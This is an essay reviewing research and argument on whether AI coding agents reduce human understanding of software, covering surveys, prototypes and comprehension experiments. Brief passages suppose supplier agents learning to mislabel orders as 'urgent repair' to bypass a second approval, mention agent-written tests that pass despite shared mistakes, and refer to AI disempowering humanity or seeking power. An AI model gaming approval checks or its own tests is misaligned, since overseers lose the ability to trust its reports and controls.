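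The permanent disempowerment of humanity is a far more extreme outcome than a baffling purchasing system, and Kulveit and colleagues support the link between them mainly with argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The claim about software requires much less progress, since agents can already use an interface built for them.

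This reshaping can happen only if people stop insisting on systems they can understand. Managers still decide what to buy, and an auditor or a court can demand that somebody state the rule a system applies. Kulveit and colleagues would count these as deliberate controls, which they expect to weaken too as companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence policy. In the purchasing example, though, the finance manager could refuse to renew the contract until the vendor fixes the form.

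### People still write the protocols

An obvious objection is that human architects are involved throughout these changes. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Lù and colleagues want a working group to write the standard for their interface. Salesforce chose to open its software to agents, and the finance manager chose the purchasing agent's purpose.

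This is true, and it rules out any literal claim that software is now building itself. But designing a part is different from designing the result. A protocol specifies how messages travel but leaves much of their content open. Lù and colleagues note that the same function for fetching a file may need different inputs on GitHub and GitLab, two sites that host code, even though both follow the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic didn't decide which pumps a firm's agent may buy. Similarly, each vendor decides to add an agent interface, and buying things by hand could become nearly impossible everywhere without any vendor deciding that it should. In a passage quoted by the blog The Frailest Thing, Winner proposed asking "What governs?" where others asked "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether some conditions shape how a technological society runs regardless of who is in charge.

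People can still change the parts they write, so it matters a good deal who writes the standards. Those people could require every rule that an agent interface enforces to be available in a form employees can read. Lù and colleagues want end users involved in the design, but they describe the group that would write the standard as experts from across machine learning, so the person who buys the pumps is unlikely to be included.

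### Cities, markets and languages

People have always lived with things that nobody designed, such as the English language. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no single person has. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its users economise without needing to know why. Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities, credited lively neighbourhoods to the separate plans of many people and blamed planners for ruining them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe how farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a consumer with coffee while mostly pursuing their own interests. On this view, software without an architect might even be an improvement.

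The comparison shows that "nobody designed it" and "nobody can understand it" are separate claims. Linguists have written good grammars of languages that no one invented, while the group that took over the compiler Naur described couldn't extend it properly, even though capable programmers had designed it. So we can't tell whether people can understand a purchasing system just from whether someone planned it.

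Software is in some ways easier to study than a city. Nobody can rerun Paris with different rents, but *The Bitter Lesson for Software* points out that systems built from agents can still be rerun and tested. The finance manager could give her agent 500 old orders and see which ones it refers to a second manager. This would give her a fair idea of how it would handle similar orders, although she wouldn't know why, and she would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

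The comparison breaks down when the participants aren't people. A language stays usable because its speakers have to understand one another, and a shopping street has to suit the people who walk along it, so neither needs an architect to remain understandable. If one firm's agents buy from another firm's agents, nothing comparable keeps their dealings in a form that people can follow. Suppliers' agents might discover that orders marked "urgent repair" go through without a second approval, and start marking more orders that way. The 500 old orders wouldn't reveal this, because they predate the change.

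## The case that people design at a higher level, and more people design

Before AI agents, an employee who filed her own expense claims would probably have said she knew how the expense system worked. She might have become less sure if asked to explain, step by step, how it turned a Swiss hotel bill into a payment in euros. If most people only thought they understood their software, agents can't take much understanding away from them.

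### How much people understood before

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people make this mistake about many everyday things, and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a causal explanation that connected each step to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

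In several versions of the experiment, people rated themselves lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) found the same illusion about devices in second and fourth graders. In Keil's (2003) example, people asked how a helicopter works seem to think they have something like a detailed annotated drawing in their heads, but they have only a rough sketch. He thinks they get by because they can rely on other people's expertise.

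This is a good reason to doubt that users once understood how their software worked, though it suggests they knew how to operate it. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with a phone, not to hear about radio waves. The employee may have been wrong to think she understood the currency conversion, but she did know how to file a claim and which categories the finance department would query. If an agent files her claims, she no longer practises what she knew.

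The experiments are weaker evidence about engineers, because the participants hadn't designed or repaired the zips. Many adults who learned to cycle as children draw a bicycle with its chain around both wheels, so the chain would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Regular cyclists rarely make that mistake. People who have worked on a system since its design, like the programmers in Naur's factory case, have an understanding of it that they could lose.

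We also can't read the fall in the ratings as a measure of missing knowledge, because part of it may be a general loss of confidence. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three experiments that explaining one thing leads people to report knowing less about unrelated things as well. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people count what they can easily look up, or ask an AI about, as their own knowledge, and predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as answers become easier to get. An engineer with an agent might then overestimate his understanding of the expense system even more.

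### Abstraction as permission to forget

Programmers have a more positive reason to be relaxed about what they don't know. The engineer who wrote the expense system in Python never read the machine instructions the processor runs, and he doesn't know which disk holds the receipts. Other people's software handles both, which gave him time to think about approval rules. If an agent now handles the approval code, he could ask whether the firm needs so many approvals.

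Haldar, a software engineer and former engineering manager, makes this argument in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, where he calls abstraction a "license to forget". Programmers went from wiring machines by hand to assembly language, compiled languages and cloud services, and he says each step frightened those who lived through it. Nobody can write an app while keeping the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind. Haldar also uses Naur's argument to support abstraction. A theory of a program has to fit in somebody's head, which is only possible if that person can treat most of the machinery as parts that behave in known ways. He concludes that people should understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision they are making.

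He also objects to the word "debt", because people often take on debt deliberately. A family takes out a mortgage to live in a house decades before it could pay cash. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to build quickly now and accept more maintenance later. On this view, a team that doesn't understand its code has taken a risk, and what matters is whether it knows how large the risk is. That is hard to judge, because the team has no equivalent of the bank statement that shows a borrower how much they owe.

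The comparison with compilers is less convincing than the rest of Haldar's argument. A programming language defines what each statement means, and a compiler has a bug if it changes that meaning when it rearranges the instructions. But a request to send meals above €60 to a second approver leaves details open, such as whether the tip counts. One agent might count it and another might not, and neither would be wrong. Making the agent give the same answer every time wouldn't solve this, because the engineer still couldn't tell from the request what that answer would be.

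Programmers who use a compiler also keep and edit the source code, and throw away the old machine instructions each time they recompile. With an agent, a team typically keeps the generated code and discards the conversation that led to it, so the next change starts from code that perhaps nobody has read. For the analogy to hold, the team would have to keep a specification, an exact statement of what the software must do, and treat the code as disposable. Haldar accepts that in most cases teams can't do this yet. He thinks they already can for some kinds of app, but doesn't say which.

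Cloud services are a better comparison for agents. They have no mathematical definition and sometimes fail, but firms build on them successfully because the provider documents what the service will do and takes responsibility when it doesn't. An abstraction can therefore be useful even if it is imperfect, as long as people can say what is guaranteed and what isn't. Agents might eventually come with similar guarantees for well-defined jobs.

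The finance manager may not need even that much. She has always described her rules in ordinary words to an engineer, who filled in the gaps and wrote code she never read. For her, an agent takes over the engineer's role. The change is much bigger for the engineer, because he used to fill in those gaps himself, and she could ask him a year later why he had done it that way. The argument from abstraction therefore works well for people who never wrote the code, but rather badly for those who did.

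Haldar was responding to a talk by Geoffrey Litt, a researcher on malleable software. Willison condensed Litt's message to "understand to participate", meaning that people need to understand enough of what agents write to stay actively involved. Haldar shares the concern about cognitive debt and agrees that losing the theory of a system is dangerous. He also accepts Bainbridge's point that people are bad at monitoring, and thinks the trouble comes from automation that is almost good enough, which distances programmers from the code without giving them grounds to trust it. Storey wants teams to slow down until they can follow what is being built, whereas Haldar's reasoning suggests making the agent's work reliable enough that programmers can forget about it.

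### Relying on code that nobody has read

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, recall that in February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "vibe coding", in which a person tells an AI what they want and forgets "that the code even exists". A year later he was writing about agentic engineering, which puts more emphasis on directing agents and overseeing their work. The change of emphasis is reasonable, because someone who doesn't read the code needs another way to find out whether it works.

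Using a personal tool may be enough to check that it works. In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, Matuschak (2026) demonstrates complicated extensions to his word processor that agents wrote without his supervising the code. He is an experienced programmer and could have read it, but he can see whether the extensions do what he wants by using them, and a fault would mostly inconvenience him. A firm that pays 3,000 people's expenses needs other checks, because it can't wait for each of them to notice a mistake.

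Such a firm can write tests. A test runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with the right answer. For the €60 rule, the engineer might submit meals at €59, €60 and €61 and check that only the last one waits for a second approver. If all three pass, he still doesn't know what happens to a meal costing 70 Swiss francs. He could also have a program generate 10,000 random claims, in every currency the firm uses, and check the rule on each. This would probably catch cases he hadn't thought of, but it would still cover only a sample of the possible claims.

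A formal proof covers every case. The engineer states a rule in a mathematical language, such as that the system never pays for a meal above €60 unless it has recorded two approvals. The agent writes the code along with a proof that the code obeys the rule, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. The engineer doesn't have to read the code or follow the proof, but does have to trust the checker and the proof's assumptions about everything outside the code, such as the service that supplies exchange rates.

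He also has to get the rule right. The rule above requires two approvals but doesn't say that they must come from different people, so one manager could approve a claim twice and the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if an employee split a €100 dinner into two €50 claims. Proofs and tests check the code against the specification, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches what the firm wants.

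This can save work. One sentence may govern a thousand lines of code, and the finance manager can argue about that sentence without knowing how the code stores approvals. She can still see that the sentence ought to mention different people. But an expense system has hundreds of rules that affect one another, and no one can write an exact rule for some of what people want from it, such as a form that isn't annoying. The engineer also knows to test Swiss francs because a Swiss claim once came out wrong and he had to fix it. An engineer who had only written specifications might not think to test them.

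Checks are even weaker if the agent writes them. If an agent misreads the request, its code and tests can share the same mistake, and the tests will pass. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent's work with tests, reviewers or models other than the one that produced it. Some of the developers they surveyed already do this by sending a design through several models in turn. One developer expects most engineering work to be refining the criteria for success rather than the code.

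Checking can therefore replace much of understanding, but not all of it. With thorough tests, an engineer can find out whether a change has broken a rule, even if he couldn't have predicted that it would. If the agent fixes the fault and the tests pass, he may not need to fix it himself. But he can't learn from tests or proofs why the rule exists or whether the firm should drop it.

### What 331 developers say they can newly do

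Developers who are moving to higher-level work ought to notice the change. In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues sent a survey to 4,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft. It included an optional question about whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Three language models sorted the 331 answers analyzed, using categories that two of the researchers had reviewed and approved. One researcher independently sorted 50 of the answers and mostly agreed with the models.

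Although the question was about new abilities, 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach. In about two-thirds of these, the developer had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity, and in the rest the job had never been worth the effort. Only 12.4% described new kinds of work that exist because of AI, such as directing agents, setting standards for them and building the tools they need. Setting standards, which the argument for checking depends on, came up in 2.7% of answers.

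These developers seem to have broadened the range of work they do more than they have moved to higher-level design. One who used to work only on the back end, the part of a system that users don't see, now works on the whole system. Another used to depend entirely on colleagues who knew SQL, a language for querying databases, and no longer does. A third spent an hour using AI to write a script that updates web portals. This developer estimated that writing it unaided would have taken 30 hours and doing the updates by hand 80, so without AI nobody would have done them. All three can get something built that they previously couldn't, which is half of design ability. The answers don't show whether they also make better decisions about what to build.

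In 35.3% of the answers, developers mentioned finding information, understanding code or learning faster, which directly contradicts the pessimists. One said they could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of days. Others asked AI for a course of exercises, or were glad they could find things out without bothering their boss. However, nobody tested what they had learned, and an engineer who stops asking colleagues also stops hearing the reasons that no one has written down.

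The survey alone can't settle much. Only 8.9% of the developers invited replied, nearly nine in ten of those in the sample said that AI helped them quite a bit or a lot, and they were asked about gains but not losses. Three of the six researchers work for Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The researchers acknowledge the limits of self-reports, and say that developers first gain reach, "which is not yet understanding". A developer who works through the agent's solution can judge the next one without help, but one who doesn't may become a "hollow orchestrator", approving work they can no longer follow. One respondent already worried about missing more of the AI's errors as their own knowledge went stale.

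### Getting out of the fixed app

Everyone in that survey could already program. The bolder claim is about people who can't, and Matuschak makes the fullest case for it. He thinks computing fell into two "accidental tyrannies". The first is the app. Software is expensive to build, so developers aim for the largest possible market, and everyone gets the same package with the same few settings. The second is programming, which became a specialism, so other people have to rely on programmers to get anything made.

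Agents alone won't end the first tyranny. In early 2026, Matuschak saw non-programmers making dashboards, toys and scripts that move data between incompatible systems, mostly for tasks peripheral to their main work. He knew of no film-makers who were using agents to reshape the editing software they spend thousands of hours in. Such programs accept plug-ins, small additions written by outsiders, but usually confine them to a side panel. A film editor who wanted to improve the main working area would have to recreate the whole program, which neither she nor a current agent can do.

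Researchers have been looking for ways around this for decades. Smalltalk, from the 1970s, let people change the system while it was running. Potluck, a prototype by Litt and colleagues at the research lab Ink & Switch, lets people turn ordinary notes into small interactive tools. Matuschak admires this work but thinks none of it is as versatile and easy to use as asking an agent for an app. He wants to combine the two approaches.

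His example is Obsidian, a word processor whose editor is built on an open-source framework called CodeMirror. Almost everything in that editor beyond plain text is a plug-in, including headings and images, so outsiders build with the same parts as Obsidian's own developers. A plug-in's code lists changes to the document's appearance, such as a yellow background for certain words, rather than making them directly. CodeMirror combines the lists from all the plug-ins by fixed rules.

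Matuschak used agents to write two of these plug-ins. He likes to read outdoors and talk to himself about the book, so the first takes a transcript of his rambling, finds where he read a few words aloud, and replaces those words with the full passage from the digital edition. The second keeps the recording attached to the transcript, so he can click on a sentence and hear himself say it. The two work together when both are on, although neither contains code written for the other. He had given up on such projects before because the programming was too intricate.

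This is impressive evidence of what agents and a good framework can do together, but the person using them was an experienced programmer who understood the framework. He says only that the combination "might" let non-programmers do the same. It also depends on a human architect, Marijn Haverbeke, who designed the rules for how plug-ins work together. Without such rules, two plug-ins that change the same piece of text can break each other, and users who can't read code would struggle to work out why. So agents may let more people design the parts of their software, but someone still has to design the base that lets those parts fit together.

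### Designers who no longer need to ask

Matuschak thinks inventing interfaces takes imagination, knowledge of the field and the ability to program. Someone who can only program can still produce something that runs, but a brilliant designer who can't program can only make drawings and has to persuade a programmer to help. The most original ideas are the hardest to explain before anyone has tried them, and Matuschak thinks many of them never become good for that reason. Ted Nelson, for example, spent fifty years promoting his own version of the web, with little chance to use it and find out what was wrong with it.

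Matuschak spent 2025 working with two designers who could program a little, but slowly. At the start of the year, they mostly had to rely on him to get an idea working well enough to use seriously, and what coding models produced became unworkable after a couple of revisions. By the end of the year, they were developing new interface ideas by themselves through weeks of revisions. One built an elaborate layout system overnight, which all three had been avoiding because it looked like a big project. The other turned pencil sketches into a three-dimensional display of real data. A couple of times, Matuschak understood what a colleague had been trying to tell him months earlier only after seeing a finished prototype.

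These two people gained design ability in the full sense, because they could get their ideas built and find out by using the results which ones were worth having. Agents may reduce the hands-on practice that Bainbridge valued for the engineer who used to write the code, while giving it to a designer who could previously only draw. She learns how the interface behaves, but not how the code works.

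Matuschak describes his own collaborators and makes no comparison. He also cares about prototypes rather than finished products. He points out that Bas Ording used rough prototypes to design how the iPhone's screen scrolls and bounces, and that none of that code shipped. A prototype doesn't have to be well made. His account doesn't settle whether non-programmers can keep software working for years as other people come to rely on it. That depends partly on how easy agent-written code is to maintain.

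The gains also came with drawbacks. Nio Ono, one of the designers, wrote of feeling "unleashed" and free to act, but in another passage described living in an eternal present, "robbed of agency" and hardly able to recognise their own goals. Matuschak says all three of them have caught themselves trading messages with agents to avoid thinking hard about a problem. If that is common, people could be producing more designs while making fewer of the decisions in them.

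### The Groundless view: AI as an exosuit

Groundless, an AI safety group founded by a researcher known as Sahil, likes the idea of personal software but thinks the general-purpose agent is the wrong way to help people. *What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025) sets out this view, though Demski warns that his account falls somewhere between Sahil's thinking and his own. He compares an agent, even a well-behaved one, to a giant robot superhero who fixes everything. Sahil wants what Demski calls *co-agency*, which is more like a robotic exosuit that a person climbs into to become the superhero. Co-agency would help almost anyone do well, while an agent itself does well wherever somebody puts it.

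This rests on a different idea of what technology is for. Automation always takes over something people already did, and Demski points out that painting doesn't fit this description because it replaced no earlier activity. Paint let people put colour where they wanted it. He calls a medium like this "high-actuation", meaning roughly that it turns intentions into results easily and in many ways. He thinks software is about to become such a medium because people can have AI build an interface for one person, which he calls *soloware*. He has made some simple examples himself.

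Sahil mainly criticizes the chatbot. He thinks it passes itself off as a person, and that its ability to attempt anything gives developers an excuse not to build an interface suited to a particular job. For expenses, his approach might produce a screen that shows an employee's trip as a calendar, because that is how she remembers her travels, with each receipt on its day and the limits beside it. She would still file the claim herself and learn the limits, instead of telling an agent to file it for her.

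That would answer the pessimists' complaint about lost practice better than anything else here. Yet soloware depends on AI that writes code, often the same agents that Matuschak uses, so the group can't reject agents altogether, but it does reject leaving them to decide what a person needs. In the group's sessions, a practitioner watches how someone works and builds or changes an interface with them. The client gets software that fits, but much of the design skill may stay with the practitioner.

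Demski expects soloware to weaken software companies' hold on their customers, because people could copy a program's features and move their data out of it. One reader of his post replied that firms pay for software more to have someone run and fix it than to get the code. Another thought that if custom-made tools were common, it would be harder to trace how anything had come about. The employee's calendar illustrates both worries. When the finance department changes its rules, no vendor will update her screen, and a colleague who takes over her job may not be able to understand the screen.

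Sahil's wider programme also assumes that AI systems won't become good at protecting themselves and seeking power until they are very capable in other ways. Demski doubts Sahil's reasons for this but thinks soloware is worth having regardless. A harder problem is that people may not want the exosuit. One sympathetic reader admitted to badly wanting the AI to just do the job in many places. The reader compared this to hiring help, which can extend what people can do but can also leave them struggling with their own paperwork.

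## Experiments on what people understand of work done with agents

Suppose the engineer has an agent add the €60 rule, and the tests pass. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much someone in his position knows about the code. They usually have people build something small with AI help, then take the help away and ask about what they built. People who had more help usually know less. The difference depends heavily on the questions, and probably on whether people can look at the code while they answer.

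### A game built with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the most direct test of an agent, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students at two American universities build a web game. The game was a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or a column. The students had 50 minutes to complete three files, one each for the page's structure, its appearance and the game's logic.

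The researchers randomly gave half the students a coding agent that edited the files itself, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other half got a chatbot that couldn't see their code, offered only generic snippets of a few lines and refused to do the task for them. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The study had no group without AI, partly because people assigned to such a group tend to use ChatGPT anyway.

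The agent users completed more of the game and finished sooner. Those who had done badly on an earlier quiz about web programming did about as well as those who had done well. Then everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, which they hadn't known were coming. A language model had written the questions from the code each student submitted, and students could see only the snippets that a question contained. There were three questions of each type:

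| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. The overall effect exceeded 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%.

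The biggest gap was in whether people could tell their own code from an alternative. Agent users did little better than guessing, which would have got them 50%. This is the least worrying gap, because the two snippets did the same thing, so someone could understand the game well without knowing which version was in the file. It is more worrying that agent users often couldn't say what a piece of their code was for.

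The questions in the last row come closest to testing whether people can predict what a change would do, and the groups scored almost the same on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how a site behaves without teaching them the code. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because the chatbot users got a quarter of these questions wrong. However, the study was too small to establish that the groups were equal, since the data are compatible with a true gap of 15 points in either direction.

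Students with more background knowledge understood their code better whichever tool they used. The agent evened out the quality of the finished games but not the students' understanding, so a teacher or manager who looked only at the games would have had trouble telling which agent users understood their code.

### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot this time, and the former agent users got five minutes to practise with it. Only 16% of the students said they had expected to have to extend their code.

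The agent group scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students who used an agent got a better game sooner and understood it less, but could still extend it about as well as the others.

Balepur and colleagues suspected that the agent users were relying on better starting code. They tested this with a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome when the others are held constant. They first predicted the extension score from a student's tool and background knowledge, allowing background to matter more with one tool than the other. Then they added how complete the first game was and how well the student had answered the questions about it.

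Students with a more complete first game did better at extending it, and so did students who understood their code better. Agent users tended to have a more complete game than chatbot users but a weaker understanding of its code. In a simplified version of the model, the better starting code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, and the weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. These two effects nearly cancel out, which would explain why the raw scores were so close. The remaining difference, about six points in the agent group's favour, was indistinguishable from zero. If the first game's accuracy is held constant, the result reverses and agent users do worse than chatbot users.

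This reversal is weaker evidence than the raw scores. The researchers assigned the tools at random, but not the quality of the first game, which depended partly on the tool. The reversal comes from comparing students whose first games were equally good, and a chatbot user who got as far as a typical agent user while writing the code herself is probably the better programmer. A 12-question background quiz can correct for only some of that difference. The marking scheme also linked the two tasks, because a game in which players couldn't place symbols automatically lost the marks for colouring them. Some of the apparent benefit of good starting code therefore came from the marking.

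The raw comparison is also closer to the engineer's situation, because he keeps the code the agent wrote. It suggests that he could add a feature himself the same afternoon. But the agent users' main file averaged about 125 lines, which a student can reread in a few minutes. If the engineer had to reread a whole expense system before changing it, good starting code would be a much weaker substitute for understanding the system.

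### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new tool while using AI to work with it. A good engineer may fail to understand a particular program, but failing to learn a tool would also affect their work on later programs. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years.

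All participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using the Trio library, with instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library. In two pilot studies, at least a quarter of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

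Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17, with an effect size of 0.74. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

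The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the errors made without AI came from misusing Trio, and people had to work out how the library behaved to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without AI learned more, which fits Bainbridge's view of how operators get to know a plant.

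The researchers watched the recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
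| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The top three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. But the best score comes from two people, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the results don't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that researchers in such trials generally randomise who gets AI, not how people use it, so conclusions about use remain observational.

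Balepur and colleagues' data do not support the advice to ask for explanations. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code at least once averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as those who pasted in the task instructions. Perhaps people ask for explanations when they are already lost. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by typing the next request. The students who approved changes file by file also had more background knowledge, but they still scored below the average chatbot user.

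Working more slowly doesn't seem to be enough either. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but didn't score noticeably better.

InfoQ (2026) quotes one critic who objects that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, and the result applies more to a colleague who joins the firm next year than to an engineer who already knows the expense system. But experienced programmers have to learn new libraries too, and in this experiment people with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience.

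### Answering with the code on the screen

Engineers don't normally have to recall their code from memory. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues let participants look at theirs. Each of the 69 participants (47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers) did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another with none, so the researchers could compare each person with and without AI. The tasks included adding features to the game Snake and writing a program to manage gift lists.

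After up to 75 minutes on a task, participants had 20 minutes to answer questions about the code they had just produced. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers threw out the trivial and meaningless ones. Some of the remaining questions asked where in the code something happened, while others asked how the program worked or why the participant had chosen a particular approach.

The typical participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for experience, task and other differences, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range of one to 11.

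That loss is much smaller than the one in the web game study, and one likely reason is that participants could look at the code while answering. After working with AI, they switched between files 87 times on average, compared with 34 times after working without it. The programs made with AI were longer, but participants also switched more often per line of code. They seem to have looked up some of what they hadn't taken in. They also took longer to answer, although that difference disappeared in the researchers' stricter analyses.

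The average also combines very different results. Undergraduates answered 82% of the questions correctly with AI and 85% without. The researchers suggest that this gap was small because the undergraduates' tasks left few design choices to ask about. Master's students who had to write a set of tests from scratch averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. AI helped more with this task than with any other, so people may understand least when AI has done most of the work. Only 12 students did that task, some with AI and some without, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

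In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants found 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot, and 66.9% in someone else's code that they had never seen. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that participants took 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively to find each fault. Prompting for code and fitting it into a program evidently teaches people a good deal about it.

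People using the chatbot wrote the code about ten minutes faster but spent about 30 seconds longer searching it for faults afterwards. At that rate, a programmer would have to search the same code about 20 times before the extra time cancelled out the saving. This calculation leaves out the consequences of the faults that people missed.

Memory probably explains part of the advantage of writing code oneself. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Someone who returned to the code three months later would remember less of either, so the gap might shrink.

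How people used the chatbot mattered here too. Those who kept more of the lines it generated and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one said that once the tests had passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self".

### Experiments that found no loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people changed an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They did better at the task with Copilot but understood the program no better. One participant passed all 13 code tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Another said Copilot let them write code without having to think about the parts of the program that the code interacted with.

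This result doesn't support the pessimists' expectation that Copilot users would understand less, but it also doesn't show the kind of learning benefit that many of the surveyed Microsoft developers reported. According to Oertel and colleagues, the experiment had 15 participants. They also describe an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people, which found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and without it. Some of those participants, whom the researchers called AI-steered, did well only while they had the AI and struggled with comprehension and new tasks. Samples this small can easily miss a moderate loss of comprehension, so neither experiment rules one out.

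InfoQ also quotes a more favourable study, which concluded that the kind of language-model use it examined "might not hinder, and could potentially aid, student performance". This finding and the high scores of some of Shen and Tamkin's participants suggest that using AI does not always reduce what people learn.

### From an hour's exercise to a working system

Of the four larger experiments, only the one with the web game used an agent that edited files itself, and it compared the agent with a restricted chatbot. Martin-Lopez and colleagues included a no-AI condition, but they didn't record which AI tools people used or how. So none of the four directly shows how much people lose by using an agent instead of working unaided. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents than with their chat assistant, because agents require even less of the user. That is plausible, but they didn't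 test it.

The models are also well behind current ones, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Oertel and colleagues used a small model that, given only the task description, failed one of the three tasks in all ten trial runs. Participants who got that task with the chatbot therefore had to correct or redirect it, and probably learned something by doing so. A current agent would leave fewer mistakes for them to find and give them less reason to look at the code. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might also write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to follow.

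All the participants in the web game study were students, but this is less of a limitation than it may seem, because the professionals in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment also answered fewer questions correctly after using AI. Experience evidently doesn't make programmers absorb code they haven't written, though it may help them work out the code later. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, better programmers found faults faster.

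The size of the programs matters more. Three of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little or no difference between their own code and the chatbot's on such small tasks, but expected a bigger difference on larger ones. People can't reread all of a large system to make up for what they missed. People who work on large systems also have colleagues, and these experiments didn't test what a team knows collectively.

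All four experiments tested people within an hour or two of writing the code, so they don't show what the engineer will know about the €60 rule next spring. Finding out whether years of delegating would weaken his general skill takes a different kind of evidence.

### Whether a better tool would avoid the loss

The web game study partly tested tool design, since the same model powered both tools. Students understood more when the tool refused to write their program for them, so the use of AI alone can't explain the loss of understanding. But the chatbot protected understanding by leaving most of the work to the students, and they completed less of the game. Showing that people can have both productivity and understanding would require a tool that protects understanding without reducing how much they complete.

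The best-known experiment comes from mathematics teaching. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised in three groups. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, which followed guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had no AI. The chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam that followed, which all students took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

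The guided tutor therefore removed the harm, but students learned no more mathematics with it than through ordinary practice, even though their marks were much higher while they used it. It also relied on teachers who already knew the right answers and the usual mistakes. Nobody can write such guidance for a change to the expense system that no one has made before. The students were also practising in order to learn, while the engineer is making the change because a manager wants the €60 rule by Friday.

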